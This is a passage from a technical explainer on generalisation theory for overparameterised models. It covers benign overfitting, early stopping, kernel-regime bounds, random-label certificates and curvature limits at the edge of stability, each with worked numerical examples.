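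The best result is again close to a test-set bound, because the examples outside the random subset serve as test data for the surrogate. The randomised and compressed surrogates had also learned from at least half of the training set before the experimenters computed their bounds, and the compressed one improved little, if at all, after that. These results certify the original network, but we learn little from them about how the structure of the data made learning possible.

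If the only goal is to certify the original network's error, using labels would work better. The experimenters set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement, and with labels for those images, a simple test-set bound would limit the error to about 7.4%. The method is more useful when labels are expensive, or for checking how much compression changes a model. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that rounding the weights to four bits changed the error by at most about two percentage points. The rounded models were still too large for a non-vacuous description-length bound.

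*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) applies a related idea to the internal activity of language models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound depends on how many features are active across a dataset and on how much the model's loss changes when its signals are rewritten this way. For GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B, the bound became non-vacuous with about 50,000 held-out samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would give a tighter bound, but argue that this would not relate the model's performance to the simplicity of its internal representations.

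## What exactly must be true of the data?

We cannot use description-length bounds to predict which data will lead training to a model with a short description. For linear regression, theorists can state an exact condition on the data. A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If there are more coordinates than training examples, it can fit any labels perfectly, as a large network can.

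### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Suppose each label is y = x·θ* + noise, where θ* is an unknown list of weights and the noise has variance σ². Even the best rule then has an average squared error of σ² on new data. A model's excess error is its average squared error minus σ².

Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly, including any noise in them, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always such a combination. Only one combination fits all the labels. Any other exact solution differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training input, so it is longer. For a single training input (2, 1) with label 5, the vectors (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all fit, and gradient descent converges to (2, 1). This is minimum-norm interpolation, where "interpolation"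 means fitting every training label exactly.

In this example, the coordinate with the larger input value also gets the larger weight. The outcome therefore depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. The covariance spectrum lists these variances. The first, λ₁, is the variance along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The second, λ₂, is the largest variance along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on.

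### Two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when an exact fit to noisy labels does little harm, which they call benign overfitting. Their condition sets aside the k strongest directions and measures the number of remaining ones in two ways:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

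If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both effective ranks equal the number of these directions. If the variances differ, both ranks are smaller than that number. For three remaining directions with variances 1, ½ and ½, r_k is 2 and R_k is about 2.7.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the expected excess error caused by the noise is, up to constant factors,

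σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

If k* is above that fraction, the excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ². The upper bound also has a term for the signal, which is small when r₀ is small compared with n. Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a spectrum benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as n grows. The last two conditions are necessary because the noise term bounds the excess error from below as well as from above.

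The theorem also assumes that the inputs' components along different directions are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the noise has mean zero for every input.

### One spectrum that passes and one that fails

For example, 1,000 training examples might have inputs with ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001. The weak variances add up to 10, so r₀ is 20. The effective rank r_k stays at or below 20 for k below 10, then jumps to a million at k = 10, when only the weak directions remain. So k* is 10, R₁₀ is a million, and the excess error from noise is about (0.01 + 0.001)σ², ignoring constants.

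The first term is the usual error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 noisy examples. The second is the error from storing the noise in the weak directions. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, but the dot product between the weak parts of two different inputs is typically only about 0.01. To fit a label error of ε, training can add ε/10 times that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction by ε on that example but by only about ε/1,000 on a new one. A thousand such changes, with random signs, add up to about 0.03σ on a new input. Its square is 0.001σ², which matches n/R₁₀. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored noise in much the same way.

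Now suppose direction i has variance 1/i², so the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The excess error then stays above a constant multiple of σ² however many examples there are, even though the first ten directions carry 94% of the total variance. Here r_k is only about k + 1.5, so it does not reach 1,000 until k is about 1,000, and in general k* is at least about n. There are too few weak directions of similar strength, so the stored noise also affects predictions on new inputs.

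For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, very few rates of decay are benign. Bartlett and colleagues proved that variances of the form 1/(i^α · ln^β(i+1)) are benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1, so that the variances barely have a finite sum. The condition is much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n.

The theorem does not directly cover very wide networks, even where these behave like linear models, because the features of such models are not made of independent components. According to *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), the linear models that correspond to wide networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) typically show "tempered" overfitting, which falls between benign and catastrophic.

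### Low-rank inputs do not qualify

Suppose we remove the million weak directions, so that all inputs lie in the ten strong ones. Learning is then easy for ordinary least squares, which has an excess error of about 0.01σ². It cannot fit the noise, because ten weights cannot match 1,000 arbitrary labels. Yet the data fails the condition for benign overfitting, since r_k never exceeds 10 and k* does not exist. The theorem requires inputs that span more than n dimensions. Even n directions of equal variance are not enough, because the excess error is then at least a constant multiple of σ².

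Adding random noise to the inputs can make an exact fit to the training data harmless. Bartlett and colleagues studied inputs whose covariance spectrum decays exponentially, with a small extra variance in each of p dimensions. An exact fit to n training examples is then harmless if and only if p is much larger than n and the total extra variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The same noise would be a defect under a theorem that relies on low-dimensional inputs.

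### Stopping before the fit is exact

The 1/i² data fails only because training continues until it fits the labels exactly. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers every step of training instead of only the last. It calls a distribution compatible with an algorithm if we can choose a set of stopping times for each sample size n so that the largest excess error over the set tends to zero as n grows. A single good step would not be enough in practice, because people choose the stopping time using noisy validation data and cannot find the best step exactly.

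For gradient descent with step size η on a fixed, infinite spectrum, Xu and colleagues proved compatibility under a much weaker condition, which lets the equivalent of k* grow in proportion to n. Training can then stop at any time much later than 1/η and much earlier than n/η. Every spectrum of the form 1/i^α with α greater than 1 is compatible, although none is benign.

Early stopping works because gradient descent fits the directions with the most variance first. After t steps, it has fitted roughly 1 − e^(−ηtλ) of the pattern along a direction of variance λ. On the 1/i² data with η = 0.5 and t = 200, it has fitted nearly all of the pattern along the first direction, 63% along the tenth and 1% along the hundredth. With 1,000 examples, the noise then adds about as much error as it would when estimating 13 weights, or 0.013σ².

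*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) relates early stopping to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Its upper bound for stopping at step t matches the one for a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt), which is 0.01 here. Weak directions also act like a ridge penalty, equal to their total variance divided by n. For the spectrum with a million weak directions, this is 10/1,000, also 0.01, so those inputs regularise as much as early stopping does on the 1/i² data.

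Xu and colleagues simulated the difference with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions.

| Variance of direction i | Excess error at the best stopping time | Excess error of the exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | 0.214 | 43.5 |
| 1/i³ | 0.077 | 10.4 |
| 1/(i·log²(i+1)) | 0.298 | 82.4 |

The last spectrum is benign if it continues forever, yet its exact fit was the worst of the three. "Benign" is defined in the limit of infinite data, and 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions are far from it.

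Early stopping does not help with every spectrum. Wu and colleagues constructed data with one strong direction of variance n^(−0.9), which carries the whole signal, and at least n² weak directions with a total variance of about 1. The weak directions act as a penalty of about 1/n, large enough relative to n^(−0.9) to shrink the signal noticeably. The excess error of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, even with noiseless labels. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a decreasing step size reduces this error to about (log n)/n.

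### Uniform convergence over exact fits only

Nagarajan and Kolter's result seemed to rule out uniform convergence as an explanation of this kind of learning. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, replied that it does explain benign overfitting in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, provided that the class is smaller. Their class contains only weight vectors that have length at most B and fit the given sample exactly. With high probability, all of them satisfy

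new-data error ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · T / n

where T is the total variance of the inputs and γ tends to zero as n grows. If the strong directions are few compared with n, T can be the total variance of the weak directions alone.

This restriction avoids the problem of the flipped datasets, because a classifier that misclassifies a flipped dataset does not fit it exactly, so a bound computed on that dataset does not have to cover that classifier.

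Koehler and colleagues also proved that the shortest exact solution has length at most about ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/T), where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the true weights. Using this as B limits the error to about (σ + ‖θ*‖√(T/n))². For the spectrum with a million weak directions, let σ and ‖θ*‖ both be 1, with the signal in the strong directions. The limit is then 1.21, leaving out factors that tend to 1. The best possible error is 1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 2. As n grows, the limit approaches σ², the best possible error. If the bound had an extra factor of 2, the limit would approach 2σ² and would no longer show that the error approaches the best possible.

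Negrea and colleagues had already recovered the benign-overfitting theorem by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate. The newer bound, from Koehler and colleagues, also shows that any sufficiently short exact solution predicts well, even if it is not the shortest. Its proof requires Gaussian inputs, and they left open whether it extends to deep networks.

### When the spectrum is not enough

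Other training methods select solutions that are small in a different sense, which changes which data is good. In some settings Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, selects the exact solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting under this and many other measures of size, without assuming Gaussian inputs. When size is measured by the largest weight, the condition requires the variance of each weak direction times the square of their number to be much smaller than n. With a million weak directions of variance 0.00001 and an n of 1,000, the product is 10 million, so the condition fails. This data is good for gradient descent, but a method that minimises the largest weight can fit all the labels with tiny weights spread over the weak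 directions, so it hardly uses the strong directions that carry the signal.

Another common preference is for the smallest sum of absolute weights. Koehler and colleagues proved that this preference can lead to benign overfitting for Gaussian inputs if the number of weak directions is exponential in n. Barzilai and Shamir kept the same covariance but let each coordinate take only two values, +s and −s. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is then at least σ²·ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it grows with more data. There are so many coordinates that every possible pattern of signs across the n examples occurs in one of them. The sum of absolute weights needed to fit the errors left by the strong direction then depends only on the largest of those errors, so a single noisy example can determine the weight on the strong direction. For this preference, therefore, no condition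 on the spectrum alone can determine whether overfitting is benign.

The labels matter too. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the labels do not follow a linear rule plus noise, the error of minimum-norm interpolation generally does not approach that of the best linear rule.

### A bound based on the entropy of the data

*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) proves a bound that depends on the data distribution but not on the model. The proof assumes that an example can take only countably many values, which is always true on a computer, and that the loss is bounded. The training algorithm must be deterministic, and its output can't depend on the order of the examples. This covers gradient descent on the full training set from a fixed starting point, but not stochastic gradient descent.

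The bound uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution Q spreads its probability. For α between 0 and 1, it is H_α = ln(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α), where the sum runs over all possible examples z. H₀ is the logarithm of the number of possible examples, and H₁, the limit as α approaches 1, is ordinary entropy. Let κ be the smallest value of n^α · e^((1−α)H_α) for any α from 0 to 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

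generalisation gap ≤ √( [ (κ + √(n·ln(2/δ)/2)) · (3 ln n + ln(2π) + ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ) ] / 2n )

The idea is related to description length. If the order of the examples does not matter, the number of times each example occurs determines the trained model. When only a few different examples are likely, the list of these counts is short, no matter how large the model is.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely photographs, each with a fixed label, and the training set consists of a million draws. At 95% confidence, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 25 percentage points. If each draw instead gets a fresh random label from ten classes, there are 10,000 possible examples and the bound rises to about 52 points. The entropy rises by ln 10, and the theorem requires at least ten times as much data for a given gap. If each photograph instead gets a random label that stays fixed across draws,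 the entropy and the bound are the same as in the first case. They should be, because the training set contains each photograph about a thousand times, so memorising the labels is enough to label new draws correctly.

Suzuki and Wang argue that the increase in entropy explains the random-label experiments. But κ is never smaller than the expected number of distinct examples in the training set. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous once about 6% of them are distinct. Nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs are distinct, so the bound is vacuous for both true and random labels. It doesn't use the fact that similar photographs tend to have the same label. It is small only when the same examples occur many times.

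This dependence on entropy is unavoidable without further assumptions. For any learner and any sample size n, Suzuki and Wang construct a distribution with e^(H_α) at most 2n on which the learner's expected error is at least 25%.

### Checking the conditions from a sample

Suzuki and Wang accept that they can't measure the entropy and then use their theorem to explain why existing models succeed. Estimating the entropy reliably takes far more examples than there are possible values, which is at least as much data as learning itself requires.

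A covariance spectrum is easier to estimate, but we can estimate only part of it from a sample. With 1,000 inputs from the spectrum with a million weak directions, the sample covariance has ten variances near 1 and 990 near 0.01. Those 990 are a thousand times too large, and the other weak directions do not appear. After removing the strong directions, we could still estimate the total weak variance from the lengths of the inputs, and R₁₀ from the dot products between them. But no finite sample shows how an infinite spectrum continues. If the variances fall roughly as 1/i over the first thousand directions, they may go on to fall as 1/(i·ln²i), which is benign, or as 1/i^1.1, which is not.

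The conditions on the labels are harder to check. When a model fits every training label exactly, no training errors remain for estimating the noise or testing whether the true rule is linear. In Gastpar and colleagues' parity example, two rules can produce the same training set even though an algorithm performs very differently on them, so checking the conditions from the training set alone can be impossible in principle.

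Early stopping is the easiest of these ideas to apply without checking its assumptions, because practitioners can use a validation set to find a good stopping time even if they don't know the spectrum.

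## Why does gradient descent fit structured labels before noise?

In linear regression, gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stopping early keeps much of the noise out of the weights. Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models while they train, and a similar rule holds for them. Theorists can use this rule to calculate from a training set how quickly a network will learn the labels and, under strong assumptions, how well it will do on new data.

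### Training in the kernel regime

If a network's weights change only slightly, the change in its output is roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. In a very wide network, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so training can finish before the sensitivities have changed much. Theorists call this the kernel regime. The network then behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the sensitivities at the random starting weights.

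A gradient step that corrects the output on one input also changes the output on others, and the kernel measures how strongly a correction carries over. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which gradient descent adjusts only the weights going into that layer. If two inputs have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, in radians, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is

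cos θ · (π − θ) / 2π

This is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values for all pairs of n training inputs form an n-by-n matrix H.

Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs and y the list of their labels. A gradient step of size η on the squared error changes u to approximately u − ηH(u − y), so it multiplies the error u − y by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of H is a pattern of values across the training examples that H only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. H has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and any list of errors is a sum of parts along them. Each step multiplies the part along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so after k steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^k of it remains.

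For two training images 10 degrees apart, the kernel is about 0.465 between the images and 0.5 between each image and itself. The pattern "same label" therefore has eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.465 = 0.965, and the pattern "opposite labels" has eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.465 = 0.035. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent removes 99% of the error in 7 steps if the labels agree and in about 260 steps if they differ. In larger training sets too, patterns that give similar inputs similar labels tend to have large eigenvalues. Random labels are spread about evenly over all n eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues.

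The weights also move further when the labels take longer to learn. To fit y exactly, they must move a distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y). The quantity under the root is the squared component of y along each eigenvector of H, divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue and summed over all the eigenvectors. For the two images, the distance is 1.4 if the labels agree and 7.6 if they differ. It is larger when they differ because a function that changes from +1 to −1 within 10 degrees has to be steep.

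### A bound computed before training

Arora and colleagues turned this distance into a generalisation bound. The networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the starting point have a Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n), however many hidden units they have. For labels of +1 and −1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

new-data error ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + a term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ)) / n)

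where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The proof uses uniform convergence, but only over the networks near the starting point, and the labels determine how large that neighbourhood must be. This makes precise, for very wide networks, the idea that training on true labels may reach a much simpler set of functions than training on random ones.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples. The labels then have a squared length of 10,000. The diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues add up to 5,000. The table gives the first term of the bound for three sets of labels.

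| Where the labels lie | yᵀH⁻¹y | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| All along an eigenvalue of 2,000 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 99% of the squared length along 2,000, 1% along 0.1 | about 1,005 | 0.45 |
| All along eigenvalues of 0.1 | 100,000 | 4.5 |

The last value is vacuous, and the middle one shows how little noise spoils the bound. For random labels, the first term is typically at least about 2, whatever the images are. The squared length of a random label vector is spread about evenly across the eigenvectors of H, and the eigenvalues average 1/2, so yᵀH⁻¹y is usually at least about 2n.

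This bound can be computed before training, unlike the spectral and margin bounds, because H and y come directly from the training set. Arora and colleagues tested it on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images each. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and was extremely slow on labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the first term of the bound and the test error rose together.

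The bound also shows which rules such a network can learn. If the label is the input's component along a fixed direction, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples, the bound's first term is at most about 0.04. Arora and colleagues proved similar limits for even powers of such components and for sums of them. These limits grow with the power, so the guarantee is strongest for smooth rules.

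The analysis assumes much more than independent examples. The inputs must have length 1, the starting weights must be small, and the smallest eigenvalue must stay above λ₀. The step size must be at most of order λ₀/n², which is far smaller than people use in practice. The theorem on training speed also requires a width that grows at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10^28 for 10,000 examples. The networks in the experiments had 10,000 hidden units, so the results suggest that the formula is useful well outside the conditions under which anyone has proved it.

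### Proofs for clustered data

The condition on the smallest eigenvalue can be stricter than necessary for well-structured data. As two training images become more alike, the eigenvalue for giving them opposite labels approaches zero, and the required width grows without limit. But if nearly identical images always have the same label, the network never has to learn to give them opposite labels.

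An earlier proof avoids the problem by assuming that the data is clustered. In *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, Li and Liang (2018) considered classes made up of l clusters each, as a handwritten digit might have several styles. Clusters from different classes must be at least a distance Δ apart, and no cluster may be wider than Δ/(8l). With ten styles per digit, each style must be at most an eightieth as wide as the minimum gap between digits. The classes don't have to be separable by a flat boundary.

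Under these conditions, they proved that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent brings the error of a wide network with one hidden layer on new data below any chosen ε. The number of examples needed is polynomial in k, l, 1/Δ and 1/ε. It does not depend on the input dimension and grows only logarithmically with the width.

The same theorem implies that a wide enough network can fit arbitrary labels, because each of N distinct training inputs can be treated as its own cluster. The required width is then polynomial in N and in the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. The same network can therefore be large enough to memorise random labels and still provably generalise from clustered data, which is consistent with the original random-label experiments.

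The proof tracks which hidden units are active on each input. Near the starting weights, few units switch on or off, so most units have the same gradient as in a simpler problem where the pattern of active units is fixed. On clustered data, training finishes while this is still true. In a test on artificial data with 20 clusters, fewer than 10% of the activations changed, and the weights moved by less than a tenth of their original length. The change in the weights had about 20 dominant directions, matching the number of clusters. On MNIST, Li and Liang saw the same effects, but less clearly. They noted that real classes may be well separated only under some other measure of distance.

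### Information and nuisance

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) did not assume clusters in the main theorem of *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*. They worked with the Jacobian, the matrix that records how sensitive each training output is to each weight. Multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose gives the kernel matrix, so the Jacobian's singular values are the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues. Patterns with singular values above a chosen cut-off span what they called the information space, and those below it span the nuisance space.

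The first simulation used a linear model with 200 examples in 500 dimensions. The clean inputs varied in only five directions, and both the inputs and the labels had added noise. The test error fell quickly over the first few steps as the model learned in the five-dimensional information space, then rose slowly as it fit noise in the nuisance space.

For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, they proved a bound on the error after a set number of steps. Its first term is

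2 · (length of the labels' part in the nuisance space) / √n

If 1% of the labels' squared length lies in the nuisance space, this term is 0.2. Another term grows with how far the weights move to fit the rest. Because the theorem does not require training to fit the nuisance part, the smallest eigenvalue can be zero. With a suitable cut-off, the required width grows only logarithmically with n.

For clustered data, the width does not need to grow with the number of training examples, but it can still be very large. With K classes of C clusters each, the width must be at least of order K⁸C⁴, which is 1.6 billion hidden units for ten classes of two clusters. The clusters must also be extremely tight. For 50,000 examples in ten classes, the noise around each centre can be at most 0.0002 times the centre's distance from the origin.

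To see where labels fall in a real network, Oymak and colleagues trained ResNet20, an image classifier with 270,000 parameters, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, aeroplanes and birds. They took the 50 strongest of about 30,000 patterns as the information space. The table shows the share of the labels' squared length that lay in this space.

| Labels | Jacobian before training | Jacobian after training |
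|---|---|---|
| True labels | 52% | 97% |
| Half of the labels replaced by wrong ones | 34% | 56% |

Fifty random directions would contain less than 0.2%, so the untrained network is already biased towards patterns related to the true labels. Some of the overlap probably has a simpler cause, which is that the labels were lists of zeros and ones, and their average alone accounts for a third of their squared length.

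With half the labels wrong, the test error was lowest after about 100 passes through the data and then rose steadily until training ended at 800. The rise came from the nuisance space. The true classes account for at most 37.5% of the squared length of the corrupted labels, and the rest is noise, so the 56% in the table suggests that the trained network had also moved some of the noise into its information space. The division between information and nuisance is therefore clearest for the Jacobian at the start of training, and a network that trains for long enough can partly adapt its strongest patterns to wrong labels.

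The initial Jacobian is also a poor guide to how well this network generalises. If the theorem covered a network this deep, the first term of the bound, computed from the initial Jacobian, would be about 1.4, because 48% of the true labels' squared length lies in the nuisance space. Computed from the trained network's Jacobian, the term would be about 0.3, because the network's features changed during training to suit the labels. Oymak and colleagues observed this adaptation but did not prove that it happens.

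One version of the theorem allows any starting weights, so it could cover a network already trained on other data. The paper also suggests applying it partway through a training run, but this would require fresh examples. If the starting weights had already memorised random labels, almost no error would be left to fit, and the formula would imply almost perfect predictions on new data.

### Using random labels as a certificate

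*RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) uses the tendency to fit true labels first to certify a trained network. The method adds unlabelled examples to the training set, gives them random labels, and trains as usual. If the network fits the real labels but not the random ones, its error on new data is guaranteed to be low.

With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. The network's error on those examples should be about the same as on the ordinary training examples, so its overall error on the random labels reveals how often it disagrees with the wrong ones. Training should fit the wrong labels it has seen at least as well as wrong labels it has not seen, so the network should disagree with new wrong labels at least as often. And with two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means giving the right one. The result is

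new-data error ≤ error on real labels + 1 − 2 · (error on random labels) + a sampling term

Suppose a network trained on 40,000 real labels and 8,000 random ones has an error of 2% on the real labels and 48% on the random ones. The first three terms of the bound add up to 6%. The sampling term is about 6.5% at 95% confidence, so the error on new data is at most about 12.5%. If the network had fitted all the random labels, the bound would exceed 100%.

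The inference from wrong labels seen in training to new wrong labels depends on the training method. Garg and colleagues justify it in three ways.

- For a method that makes the fewest possible mistakes on the combined training set, they proved it without further assumptions. Finding such a solution is usually too hard in practice.
- For linear models trained by gradient descent on the squared error, they proved it under a stability condition, that removing one training example changes the error on new data very little on average. This result extends to networks in the kernel regime.
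- For ordinary deep networks, they assume it.

The assumption is plausible, but it excludes some methods. For example, a method could work out the true rule, use it on the training inputs and answer at random everywhere else. It would fit the real labels, disagree with the wrong ones and pass the test, but its predictions on new inputs would be no better than guesses.

In the experiments, the bound never fell below the true error. The table shows results for ten classes, with one random label for every five real ones. The first column of figures leaves out the sampling term. Including it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 30.7 points at 90% confidence.

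| Dataset and network | Guarantee without sampling term | Full guarantee | Test accuracy | Best accuracy without random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

All four guarantees are better than guessing, but the full ones are far from tight. They also require early stopping or weight decay, because a network trained for long enough fits the random labels too. Garg and colleagues do not propose the method as a general replacement for a test set, and they do not prove that a network will learn the true labels first. The certificate detects when this has happened, and the eigenvector account is one explanation of why it happens.

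### What the newest theorems still assume

Recent theorems cover networks of any depth and give optimal or nearly optimal error rates, meaning that no method could do substantially better on every problem that meets the same conditions. Those conditions still require the labels to suit the kernel.

In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues point out that the smallest eigenvalue of H tends to zero as the training set grows, which makes the condition used by Arora and colleagues hard to satisfy. They assume instead that a linear classifier using the network's initial sensitivities as features can separate the two classes with margin γ. Under this assumption, an L-layer network's expected loss on new data, averaged over training steps, is of order L⁶/(nγ²), apart from logarithmic factors.

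This condition is closely related to yᵀH⁻¹y. If H has no zero eigenvalues, some linear classifier on these features has a margin of at least 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y), so labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues have a large margin. Random labels may also be separable, but their margin must shrink about as fast as 1/√n, since otherwise the theorem would imply that they can be predicted better than by guessing.

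Li and colleagues tested the rate on strings of d values, one of them zero and the rest positive or negative, with a label that depends only on the first two values. Here 1/γ grows in proportion to d, so the predicted error is of order d²/n. Networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units had a test error of about 0.15·d²/n. But the theorem requires a width of at least n³L¹⁶/γ⁸, and for 10,000 examples and three layers, n³L¹⁶ alone is more than 10^19.

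For regression, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, need no margin and no lower limit on the eigenvalues. They require the target function to be smooth in a sense that depends on the kernel. Over the whole data distribution, the kernel has eigenfunctions in place of eigenvectors. If the target has coefficient cᵢ along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λᵢ, the condition is that, for some β > 0,

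Σ cᵢ² / λᵢ^(2β) is finite

When β is larger, less of the target can lie along weak eigenfunctions. For β = 1/2, the sum corresponds to yᵀH⁻¹y with noiseless labels and unlimited data.

A second condition limits how slowly the eigenvalues fall, through a number p between 0 and 1, where p = 1 is always allowed. If 2β + p is greater than 1, the excess error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+p)), apart from logarithmic factors. With p = 1, this is n^(−1/2) for β = 1/2 and n^(−4/5) for β = 2. Training must stop after about n^(1/(2β+p)) steps, and the required width is polynomial in n. With p = 1, β = 1/2 and 10,000 examples, this means about 100 steps and a width of at least 10^30.

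A companion paper, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves the same rate for smooth activations under the same two conditions. In that case, the width must be about 10^10 times the input dimension, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

Its proof compares the trained network with gradient descent on the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network. After T steps of size η, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most of order (ηT)⁴ divided by the width, ignoring factors that depend on dimension and depth. The kernel method's guarantee therefore applies to a wide enough network too, but by the same argument the network can do hardly any better than the kernel method. These theorems do not cover any advantage that a network gains by learning new features, as ResNet20 did. Li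 and colleagues also leave open whether their estimates extend to weights far from the starting point.

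## How does the shape of the inputs limit memorisation?

The kernel-regime theorems cover networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Other work lets the weights move any distance and studies which solutions gradient descent can stay at. With a large step size, gradient descent cannot stay where the loss is sharply curved. For some input distributions, this rules out networks that memorise noise.

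### Where gradient descent can settle

If the training loss has curvature λ along some direction in weight space, and the weights are a distance z from a minimum in that direction, then the slope of the loss is λz and a gradient step of size η moves the weights to (1 − ηλ)z. (In the kernel regime, a multiplier of the same form determined how fast a network fits each pattern of labels.) If λ is greater than 2/η, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

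Gradient descent with step size η can remain at a minimum only if the largest curvature in any direction is at most 2/η. With η = 0.4, this limit is 5. If the curvature is 4, each step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by −0.6, so the weights settle. If the curvature is 6, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.4, which makes it about 29 times as large after ten steps.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training often reaches this limit. The largest curvature rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a state called the edge of stability. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why training does not break down. The weights swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and these swings slowly push them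 towards regions with less curvature.

### From curvature to weights

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, turned the limit on curvature into a limit on the weights. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on the squared loss:

f(x) = Σ vₖ · max(0, wₖ·x − bₖ) + β

Unit k fires on the inputs for which wₖ·x is greater than bₖ, which lie on one side of a flat boundary. On that side it adds a slope of size |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖ to the output, which we can call its strength. If the largest curvature is at most 2/η, the strengths satisfy

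Σ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖·gₖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)·√(2L)

where R is an upper limit on the length of the inputs and L is the training loss, half the mean squared error. The left side is a weighted path norm, and the weight gₖ depends on the training inputs:

gₖ = p²·m·√(1 + a²)

Here p is the share of training inputs on which the unit fires, m is the average distance of those inputs past the unit's boundary, and a is the length of the average of those inputs. We calculate the same value for the inputs on the other side of the boundary, and gₖ is the smaller of the two.

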